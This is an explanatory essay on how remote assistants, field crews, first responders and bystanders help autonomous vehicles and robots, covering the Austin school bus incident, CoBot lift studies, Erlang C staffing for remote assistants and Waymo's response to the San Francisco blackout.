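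A stopped car stays still during the connection delay, but the scene around it can change. Most of that change happens while the assistant is looking and thinking. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 40 cm during a 300 ms delay and 7 m in the five seconds an assistant might take to decide. However good the connection is, an assistant may draw a path across a clear pavement and send it after someone has walked into the way. The car therefore has to check the path again before it moves.

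Most companies do not use remote assistants for split-second guidance, although Markey's office warns that every millisecond counts when a car in a dangerous situation needs help. An exchange that takes seconds cannot prevent a collision half a second away, and Waymo says it does not use assistance for that purpose. The office's stronger point is that no federal standard or research has established how much delay remote assistance can tolerate. A delay of several seconds could matter if the car were still moving or if an assistant mistook an old image for a live one.

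### The Austin school bus

The best-documented case of wrong advice involved a stationary car and an assistant in the United States. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video, including recordings from the bus's cameras.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The road has two through lanes in each direction, with no barrier separating the directions, and a 35 mph limit. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs that swing out from its side. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and remain stopped.

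An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".

The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles had now passed the bus illegally, and the Waymo car was the only one that NTSB describes as having stopped first. None of them hit anyone.

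In this case the onboard system behaved cautiously until a person gave it an authoritative answer that the law did not require it to wait. The checks that companies emphasise would not necessarily have helped. If the lane ahead was clear, the car could pass without hitting anything, but the law is meant to protect children who have not yet stepped into the road. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports another Austin case, in which a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

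A missing US licence or an outdated picture from a slow connection seems unlikely to explain the assistant's answer, though Markey's office asks about both. The assistant worked in Michigan, where Waymo requires a licence and reports a median delay of about 150 ms. An ordinary delay should have made little difference because the car was stationary and the stop arms stayed out until after it had left. The video could still have frozen or been badly degraded. NTSB has not said what the assistant saw, how long they took, or why they answered as they did.

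The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm extended?" would have made the assistant look for each feature and given the software two specific answers to compare with its own detections. The four cars that had already driven past might also have misled the assistant, if they were visible in the video.

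The NTSB released these findings on 3 March 2026 and calls them preliminary. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* put the investigation's likely length at 12 to 14 months, so the NTSB may not issue an official finding of the cause before 2027.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes Waymo's earlier school bus incidents to software, so remote assistants should not be blamed for them. After an update in August 2025, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it and move the car off to let the bus pass. Waymo linked 12 citations to this error and finished installing a correction on 17 November, eight weeks before the Oltorf Street incident. The correction changed the car's software, so it could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer.

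On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that correction was adequate. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had installed the correction. Nobody has said publicly how many of those incidents involved a remote assistant. Waymo says it has received no citations of this kind since March 2026.

The company also maintains that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The other five vehicles on Oltorf Street did no better, but one morning on a single street is weak evidence about human drivers in general.

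### Why people give wrong answers

A person who connects to a car needs time to understand the scene. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes on a monitor for 1 to 20 seconds. The participants then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their placement improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. An assistant who answers in three seconds may know where things are but only roughly how they are moving. Rewinding the video should help, but it also takes time.

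Cameras make this harder. *Moonlight in Miami* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) reports that robot operators in a 16-hour search-and-rescue exercise spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than steering it. A robotaxi's cameras cover far more than those robots' narrow view from close to the ground, but a wide picture leaves fewer pixels for each object. The sign on a school bus's stop arm is about 45 cm across. In a video 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, it would span about 18 pixels from 30 metres away, and compression could blur it further. A still image taken between flashes can also make a flashing light look unlit.

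Rare dangers are easy to miss, even for people who are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools among other objects on a screen. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If 99 of 100 requests about a certain kind of scene turn out to be harmless, an assistant may come to expect the harmless answer and stop searching too soon.

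Fatigue is a related problem. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report occasional double steps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. The decline may be smaller for robotaxi assistants, whose job is more varied because most wait for requests instead of watching a continuous feed.

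Companies differ widely in how they allow for fatigue. May Mobility gives its assistants ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work, in addition to lunch, whereas Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo lets its assistants log out whenever they feel tired, but it measures them on both speed and accuracy, which could discourage them from double-checking their answers.

The wording of a question can change the answer. Loftus and Zanni (1975), in *Eyewitness Testimony*, showed students a film of a car accident and asked some whether they had seen "a" broken headlight and others whether they had seen "the" broken headlight. When the film showed no broken headlight, 7% of the first group and 15% of the second said yes. The experiment tested memory, whereas an assistant can look at the live video, but it still suggests that a prompt that presupposes something ("confirm that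 the road is clear") will get more agreement than one that leaves the matter open.

A proposed plan also shows the assistant what the machine has concluded. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied the effect of such advice in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simulated flight task. People who had only their instruments responded correctly to 97% of certain events. People who also had an automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the same events when the aid failed to mention them, although their instruments were just as clear. Like robotaxi software, the aid was usually right, which is probably why they stopped checking their instruments.

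Herrmann calls this over-trust, meaning more trust than the system's reliability justifies. Constant suspicion would also be a mistake, since it makes people check everything and override good decisions. He recommends encouraging people to decide for themselves before they look at the machine's proposal. For a remote assistant, this could mean showing the video first and the car's plan a few seconds later. The delay would be reasonable at a school bus but wasteful for a query about whether a passenger has left a bag behind.

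None of these experiments involved robotaxi assistants, whose training and tools should make them more accurate than students in a laboratory. The companies could measure their assistants' accuracy directly by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into live requests. They already audit samples of past sessions, but an audit may miss an error if the reviewer also sees the car's interpretation and finds it just as convincing as the assistant did.

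### Whether advice can be dangerous

The industry says that a remote assistant only advises and the car decides. TÜV SÜD, a testing company that Waymo hired to audit its practices, confirmed in 2025 that they matched an industry definition of remote assistance. This is useful evidence that assistants were not secretly driving the cars. But the definition was written by a consortium of companies, with Aurora leading the work, and meeting it does not show that the assistants' answers are correct.

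Aurora also argues that its trucks do not depend on assistance for safety because they have a fallback for unanswered requests. A wrong answer is a different hazard because it can cause a vehicle to leave a safe position. On Oltorf Street, it would have been safer if the assistant had not replied.

Zoox makes the stronger claim that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a risk. Markey's office responds that the school-bus case casts doubt on such assurances and that remote assistants "command significant power" over the cars. That case, which involved Waymo, shows that an automated driving system's ability to refuse advice does not always make bad advice harmless, though it cannot establish how Zoox's software would behave.

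A car that pulls over when its connection fails may need an assistant to continue its trip, but it needs one to stay safe only if it can't reach a suitable stopping place alone. The companies say their cars can do this. Markey's office overstates its case when it argues that cars must depend on assistants to get through danger because they pull over when the connection fails.

It is also hard to know how often advice has gone wrong. Markey asked all seven companies for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said there had been none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla left the question out of its reply, though its staff can drive cars directly. Waymo sent its letter on 17 February 2026, five weeks after the Oltorf Street incident, and NTSB made the assistant's "No" public two weeks later.

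A car could keep more of the decision for itself by treating a person's answer as evidence to combine with its own. Suppose its software puts the chance that a bus's signals are active at 70%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance is

0.7 × 0.01 ÷ (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%.

The chance that the school bus's signals are active is low, but if illegally passing the bus is a thousand times worse than waiting another minute, the car should go only when that chance is below about 0.1%. It should therefore wait or ask someone else. If the software had been 99% sure that the signals were active, a "No" from the remote assistant would leave the chance at 50%, and the disagreement itself would be a good reason to wait.

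If the two assistants make their mistakes independently, a second "No" would reduce the 2.3% to about 0.02%, low enough to let the car go. But two people looking at the same blurred picture could easily make the same mistake, so the second assistant should see a different camera view or get a differently worded question.

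## Help from people beside the machine

A remote assistant cannot do physical work at the scene, however well they understand it. If a passenger leaves a robotaxi's door open, the car cannot drive until someone shuts it, as The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* explains. Someone also has to be there to wipe mud off a camera, free a wheel from a ditch or tow a car that has lost power.

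Three groups of people do this work: field crews and contractors paid by companies, police officers and firefighters who find machines in their way, and strangers nearby who sometimes help. Waymo has its own roadside crew and uses a towing company for cars without power. It has also tried a cheaper way to get open doors closed, a pilot in Atlanta that alerts nearby drivers for DoorDash, a food delivery platform (Euronews, *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*, 2026). One driver reported an offer of $6.25, plus $5 for proof that the door was shut, and Fortune (2026) puts the highest payment at $24.

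If passengers left a door open on one ride in a thousand, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would produce 400 door-closing jobs a week. At $11.25 each, these would cost $4,500, which is very little for a company of Waymo's size. The blocked lane probably matters more. Waymo expects its future vehicles to have automated doors, which would make the job unnecessary.

### Robots that plan to be helped

The CoBots, office robots at Carnegie Mellon University, could find their way around a building but had no arms, so they could not press a lift button. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) proposed *symbiotic autonomy*, in which robots and people make up for each other's limits. The robot runs errands for the people in a building, and they help it with whatever it cannot do.

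*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how a CoBot's software planned a route as a series of points and marked, before the robot set off, those where it would need help to continue. A lift journey had three such points. Outside the lift, the robot asked someone to press the button, say which lift had arrived and hold the door. Once inside, it asked for the right floor, and then it needed someone to tell it when it had arrived. If the person named the wrong floor, the robot detected the mistake as it left the lift, using a sensor that read markers the researchers had placed outside the doors. It then planned a new route and asked for help again.

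The researchers ran one robot, CoBot-2, on four floors for two hours every weekday over two weeks. It completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes.

| Activity | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h 17 min | 68% |
| Waiting for someone to move out of its way | 36 min | 7% |
| Waiting for help with the lift | 1 h 2 min | 11% |
| Waiting for the people it was serving | 1 h 18 min | 14% |

The robot spent a quarter of its time, or one minute per task, waiting for help. If it waited more than five minutes at a lift, it emailed the researchers, but Veloso and colleagues say it rarely needed to.

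Sixty-six of the tasks involved the lift, where the average wait was about a minute, even though people normally used the lifts only once every five or ten minutes, depending on the floor. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) explain that the waits were short because people were following the robot around out of curiosity. The researchers expected longer waits once the novelty wore off, so they designed a way for the robot to go and find someone.

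Helping is least trouble for a person already at the lift, because they are about to press the button anyway. Someone in an office has to stop working and walk there. Rosenthal and Veloso asked 50 people to judge imaginary cases. Most thought the robot should look for someone at the lift first, and 80% said they would be more willing to leave their office if it had already done so. Most said they would walk up to 15 metres to help. After a useful trip, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, but only 47% would if they had found someone else at the lift who could have helped.

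The robot's software used these preferences to choose which office to go to. It scored each office on its distance, the chance that the person was in and willing to help, how recently and how often they had helped, and the risk that they would make an unnecessary trip.

Rosenthal and Veloso used the solution to the ski rental problem to decide how long a robot should wait at the lift before leaving to fetch someone. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last should rent skis until the rent paid equals the purchase price, and then buy. This never costs more than twice the best choice. Similarly, a robot that needs three minutes to fetch someone should wait three minutes before leaving. It then takes no more than about six minutes in total if the first person it asks agrees to help.

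In simulations, waiting at the lift took five or ten minutes on average. Going straight to an office almost always took less than three minutes but interrupted someone every time. The combined method visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one. A simple calculation gives similar reductions. If people arrive at random every five minutes on average, the chance that one comes within three minutes is 1 − e^(−3/5), or 45%. If they arrive every ten minutes, it is 26%.

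When the researchers tried this on the real robot, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to look for someone. Rosenthal and Veloso compare this favourably with the five to ten minutes of waiting at the lift alone, but the 190 seconds exclude the time needed to find a person and bring them back.

People still kept helping the robots for years. *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) reports that four of them had covered more than 1,000 km in three years. But the helpers worked at a university known for robotics and could send a CoBot on their own errands, whereas a pedestrian who frees a delivery robot stuck on a kerb gets nothing in return.

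How a robot asks for help also matters. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) describes a tour guide robot that needed visitors to operate the lift. Visitors were more helpful when the robot told them what it could not do, but not when it told them what it intended to do. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues add in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* that a robot that asks too often or at bad moments annoys people, while one that asks too rarely may not finish its work. They therefore model how helpful a particular person is likely to be in a particular situation.

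### Recovering a stopped vehicle

Most research on safe stops ends when the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examine what has to happen next. They consider only privately owned cars, but much of their analysis also applies to robotaxis.

The remote operator first has to find out why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons in three groups: failures within the car's operational design domain (ODD), arrival at the edge of the ODD, and events that the designers did not consider. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain ends, but one with a failed power supply will not recover by waiting. The operator gets most of this information from the car, so if the fault has also cut off its data, they may have to ask the passengers or send a technician.

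Someone also has to secure the scene, which the paper hardly discusses. As with any breakdown, the people inside need a safe place to wait, and approaching drivers need a warning. A driverless car might also set off while a technician is kneeling in front of it, so anyone who works on the car needs a way to disable its driving software and a clear sign that the software is disabled.

Next, the operator does a "health check" and decides whether the car should rejoin traffic, move to a better place to stop or stay where it is. European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The rules do not cover how to handle a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply.

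Moving a damaged car is risky because the connection could drop halfway, the car could swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers might not expect a stationary vehicle to start moving. In the earlier illustration, a car stopped in a live lane had a 1 in 100,000 chance per minute of being hit. If a field crew needs half an hour to arrive, the total risk of leaving the car there is about 1 in 3,300, so moving it to the shoulder is worthwhile only if that is less dangerous. The risk per minute would be higher on a motorway, and Kröger and Brettin say there should be a strong incentive to get the car out of the lane. A car on the shoulder of an ordinary road can usually stay there until someone collects it.

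The last step is to restart the car or tow it away. In Germany, the remote operator may approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another. Switzerland is stricter and allows only a driver on the spot to move a car that cannot leave its position by itself. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions in the regulations for removing a car that cannot continue.

Kröger and Brettin's evidence comes from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, who worked through five causes as chains of yes-or-no questions. These chains show how many decisions an operator may face, but not how often each arises. Kröger and Brettin conclude that on-site help seems indispensable, at least while autonomous cars are new. They also suggest that if a car could only stop somewhere unacceptably dangerous, perhaps it should not drive there. This is sensible, and it would apply even more to fleets,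 since a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for five.

### When police and firefighters move the car

Emergency responders often cannot wait for a field crew. Waymo puts a telephone number on the side of its cars and lets responders disengage the driving system and drive the car away. A police officer did this, while in contact with the company, during the response to the Austin mass shooting in March 2026. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), the officer took nearly a minute to disengage the system and drive the car into a nearby parking garage, and Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance that the car had blocked took another route. A spokesperson for the local emergency medical service told Axios, in *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), that the officer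 had followed established protocol and that the incident had no significant effect on patient care.

The Austin Chronicle reports that four or five Waymo cars queued at a nearby junction the same night, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police officers tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, as they would with human drivers, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistants.

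Other recoveries took longer. In August 2025, a fire near Interstate 280 in Redwood City, California, forced traffic to turn round, but a Waymo car could not, even with remote help. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) says that a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* says that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's emergency line during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

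Official data on how often first responders move stuck robotaxis are scarce. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which responders took control of a Waymo car and moved it out of traffic. That count comes from press reports, and Waymo declined to say how often responders do this.

Accounts of the power cut also conflict. Jalopnik writes that more than a thousand cars stopped and that emergency services had to remove about 60 of them. Blasting News' *Waymo, robotaxi in panne* (2026) says that Waymo's own crew moved dozens of cars and responders moved some. Both outlets were summarising other journalists' work, so neither account is certain. San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, testified only that police had to help at at least four intersections, sometimes by calling Waymo or a tow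 truck and sometimes by moving the cars themselves.

A count of moved cars would also leave out the work of handling emergency calls. During the power cut, people rang 911 to report frozen cars, tying up lines that others needed. Sleeping passengers lead to emergency calls too. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

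### Help the machine did not request

In all these cases, someone knew there was a problem. Marron and colleagues point out that a machine may not detect that it needs help, and that its designers should still make it possible for others to help it.

The simplest measure is a printed sticker that identifies the machine and its owner, since it works even when the power and the data link have failed. A screen could also show what is wrong. But the telephone number is useful only if staff answer it promptly, and it was almost useless to the caller who spent 53 minutes on hold. Responders need a different line from the one passengers use, and a company could test it by calling it unannounced during a storm or a street festival.

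Marron and colleagues also want passers-by to be able to warn a vehicle of danger ahead. A human driver can wind down the window to hear a pedestrian shouting that the bridge is out. A driverless car could have an outside microphone or a help button that connects the pedestrian to a remote assistant. Some warnings would be pranks, but under the rule for deciding when a request is worthwhile, the car should take even unreliable warnings seriously if the danger is great enough. If only one warning in 50 is genuine, the car should still slow down to check when ignoring a genuine warning would do more than 50 times as much harm as a needless delay.

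This reasoning works because slowing down usually does little harm. Telling a car to go is more dangerous, so a stranger should be able to make a car pause or call its remote staff, but not make it proceed. Police officers need more authority, so the car has to recognise who is a police officer.

A manual mode is the hardest of these features to protect, because whatever lets a firefighter move a car quickly could also help a thief. Having the company confirm each request by telephone, as in Austin, keeps thieves out but takes time and fails when the network does. A physical key would work offline. Many American fire departments already use master keys for lockboxes on buildings, but anyone who stole a master key for robotaxis could open a whole fleet. Designers could limit the damage by restricting manual mode to walking pace and a few hundred metres, and by having the car record who used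 it. Firefighters could still clear a lane, and the car would be much less attractive to steal.

### Who bears the cost

Carroll told a public hearing in March 2026 that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars, and that this was untenable. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that when city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo would free responders for other work, a company representative pointed to the 1,000 San Francisco responders it had helped train online. Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do the job, only with better training.

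His criticism is fair because a public employee still does the work, even if training can cut a recovery from ten minutes to two. Waymo has also told officials that it has trained more than 30,000 responders worldwide, which reflects its effort but also suggests that it thinks many people may need the skill.

The company defends manual mode more convincingly. It says that responders asked for the ability to move its cars, that it does not want this to become the default, and that it tries to have cars clear the lane on their own. In an emergency, a police officer beside the car will nearly always be faster than a crew driving across town, so removing this option would be foolish. Human-driven cars also block ambulances and break down, though their drivers can usually respond when a firefighter shouts at them to move. Without a count of interventions per mile for both, nobody can tell whether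 robotaxis create more of this work than the cars they replace.

Dedicated crews answer the objection only if there are enough of them when many cars break down at once. Waymo has not disclosed the size of its roadside team, and crews that can handle scattered breakdowns may not be able to reach dozens of cars during a power cut, when responders are busiest.

Paying door-closers is reasonable because they can turn the job down, but a police officer on the way to a shooting can't refuse to move a car that is in the way. Cities could charge companies for each car that responders have to move, as many already charge for repeated false fire alarms. The fees would probably be small compared with a robotaxi company's revenue, but the invoices would provide a count of these incidents, which is missing now. Governments have begun to put pressure on companies in other ways. Moon (2026) reports in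 *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that the regulator has identified a pattern of interference and demanded a solution. Texas will require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### Machines that nobody can reach

At sea and on Mars, no bystander can press a button, so designers have to build in some of the help that people would otherwise give. An ocean glider typically carries a weight that it can drop in an emergency to float to the surface. Dropping the weight ends the mission but gives the owners a good chance of getting the glider back.

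Uncrewed ships can carry spare generators and pumps, but no one is aboard to install spare parts. In 2022, the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, an uncrewed research vessel, had electrical trouble while crossing the Atlantic and diverted to the Azores for repairs. After another fault, it ended its crossing in Halifax, Canada, instead of the United States. Its operators could redirect it from land, but it had to reach a port before anyone could fix it.

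Mars rovers have six wheels, each with its own motor, so they can keep going if one fails. When a front wheel on NASA's Spirit rover stopped turning in 2006, engineers drove the rover backwards and let it drag the wheel. Engineers also keep test rovers on Earth, where they can reproduce a problem and test solutions before sending commands. When Spirit sank into soft sand in 2009, a person beside it with a shovel might have freed it in an afternoon. After months of tests and attempts to free it remotely, NASA gave up and used it as a stationary laboratory.

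Engineers sometimes find a new use for a tool the machine already has. In 2021, dust on the solar panels of NASA's InSight lander was reducing its power, and the lander had no brush to clean them. The team used the lander's robotic arm to trickle sand beside one of the panels. The wind blew the grains across the panel, where they carried off some of the dust and raised the power output slightly.

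## How many helpers a fleet needs

Remote assistants and field crews can help a machine only when they are free, so a fleet operator has to decide how many people to keep on duty. A number that is enough on an ordinary afternoon may be far too small in an emergency.

### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of machines one person can support *fan-out*. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to restore it to full performance. Then

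fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

The division gives the number of other robots the person can help while the first runs alone, and the 1 is for the first robot. If a robotaxi drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, fan-out is 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60 vehicles per helper.

This is an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. A person helping 60 cars would be busy every minute and could keep up only if requests never overlapped. If requests arrive at random instead, about 37% of minutes bring none and about 26% bring two or more. The helper cannot use the idle minutes to handle later requests, so a queue forms, and there is no spare time to clear it.

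Interaction time may also rise with the number of machines. *Fan-out*, an earlier paper by Olsen and Wood from the same university, divides it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, solving the problem and entering the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations. If this raised the time per request from 60 to 90 seconds, fan-out would fall from 60 machines to about 40.

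Olsen and Wood also found that neglect time is hard to measure in advance. They placed simulated robots at random, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before finishing or getting stuck. The robots ran much longer in these tests than in actual use, because people saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robots with distant goals. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person thinks it can. They report that the two most common models overestimate fan-out.

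A robotaxi usually determines when it needs help, so its neglect time depends partly on its threshold for requesting help. During a power cut, a car that must request confirmation at every dark traffic light has a short neglect time, even if it could cross every junction safely by itself.

### The chance of having to wait

Call centres have a similar staffing problem. In 1917, Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published a formula, now called Erlang C, for the probability that a caller has to wait because all the staff are busy.

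Let *N* be the number of helpers and *a* the average number of requests per minute multiplied by the average minutes per answer. As long as *a* is less than *N*, it is also the average number of helpers busy at any moment. The probability of waiting is

*P* = *B* ÷ (*B* + *S*),

where *B* = (*a*^*N* ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. *S* covers all the cases in which at least one helper is free, and *B* covers those in which none is. Requests that have to wait do so for an average of one answer time divided by *N* − *a*.

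The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, that answer times follow an exponential distribution, that any helper can take any request, and that no request leaves the queue unanswered.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Companies do not publish how often their cars request help or how long each answer takes, so the example again assumes that each vehicle makes one request an hour and that each answer takes one minute. With all 3,000 vehicles on the road, that makes 50 requests a minute, so *a* is 50.

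| Assistants on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | Nearly all | Grows without limit |
| 51 | 98% | 84% | 1 minute |
| 55 | 91% | 38% | 12 seconds |
| 60 | 83% | 12% | 6 seconds |
| 70 | 71% | 0.5% | 3 seconds |

Fan-out alone gives 50 assistants (3,000 ÷ 60), the worst row of the table. With 70, only one request in 200 has to wait. The extra 20 people also give everyone some rest, which matters because human-factors researchers often treat being busy for about 70% of working time as a rough limit for people who supervise machines.

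The result for 70 assistants is somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes that any of them can take any request. Waymo certifies its agents for particular types of request, and its 70 include the Event Response Team. If two groups of 35 each handled half of the requests and could not take the other's, 4% of requests would wait instead of 0.5%.

Now suppose demand rises by half, to 75 requests a minute. Seventy assistants can answer only 70, so the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and each will wait over four minutes for an answer. Slower answers also add to the workload. At the original 50 requests a minute, the 70 assistants would fall behind if the average answer took longer than 84 seconds.

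### What a staffing ratio reveals

Waymo has 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. This ratio limits how often the cars can get help, but the actual rate could be almost anything below that limit. Seventy people cannot steer 3,000 cars, but they could answer up to 4,200 one-minute requests an hour, or one from each car every 43 minutes. If an answer took 15 seconds, each car could send a request every 11 minutes. Human Progress takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of driving without human input, and contrasts it with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule.

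Ratios from small and large fleets are also hard to compare. A company with 60 cars and two assistants has only 30 cars per assistant, but at the same request rate a third of its requests would wait, for a minute on average. It does worse than Waymo would in the example because when one assistant is busy, only one other can take the request.

Other machines have very different ratios. A pilot and a sensor operator commonly share the controls of one large military drone, and robotics researchers have recorded ratios from two or three operators per robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. The differences come largely from the operators' tasks. An operator who searches every image for survivors has no time to spare, however well the robot drives, while a robotaxi assistant is needed only when a car sends a request for help.

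### Why requests arrive together

Erlang's least realistic assumption is that requests are independent. If a fleet averaged 50 independent requests a minute, chance alone would produce a minute with 75 or more about once a day. A whole hour averaging 75 a minute would be 27 standard deviations above the mean, which would practically never happen by chance. If a fleet has such an hour, its requests must have a common cause.

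Requests for help from different cars have many causes in common. The cars run the same software, so an update that lowers its confidence in identifying one kind of lane marking affects all of them that day. They also share a map, so one missing road closure can send dozens of cars to the same barrier. A storm can reach every car in a city within minutes. If the mobile network fails, no answers get through, and when it returns, the waiting cars may all send requests at once. A power cut can knock out traffic lights, weaken the phone network and disable the depots where the cars recharge. Stopped cars then hold up other cars, which also request help.

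Larger fleets are more vulnerable to such surges if their operators staff them only for random variation. Under the same assumptions, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 380 assistants to keep the share of waiting requests near 0.5%. Each assistant would cover about 53 cars, compared with about 43 in a fleet of 3,000 cars with 70 assistants. But a 15% rise in demand would overwhelm the larger fleet's assistants, whereas the smaller fleet's could absorb a rise of almost 40%.

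### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described its cars' response in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, and for the first few hours the cars had little trouble treating those junctions as four-way stops. At about 3 p.m. the company began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

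Sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross a junction. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the transcript of a January hearing, Waymo's lawyer explained that the company had deliberately biased its cars towards asking during early deployment. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Cars waiting for confirmation stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion.

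Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about ten a minute if the crossings were spread evenly from noon to midnight. The 70 assistants in the example could have handled ten extra requests a minute, even if every crossing had required a one-minute answer. So either the requests were heavily concentrated in the evening, answers took much longer than a minute, or fewer people were free. Waymo has not released the hourly figures that would show which.

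Waymo first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then disclosed it three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes cars stuck in traffic, so not every stop involved a dark signal. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this confuses stops with vehicles. The Voice of San Francisco reports Waymo's explanation that some cars stopped more than once.

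The filing also helps resolve conflicting accounts of who moved the cars. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved a car twice. SFCTA gives similar numbers. The claim that emergency services removed about 60 cars therefore seems wrong.

Even so, the stops had serious effects. SFCTA reports that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes and that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, but that line was overloaded too, so the people who could have told Waymo which cars to move first had to wait with everyone else. The mayor got through quickly by contacting the company's executives.

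Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This seems right, because Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge. In its defence, Waymo said that it had kept running so passengers could finish their trips, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

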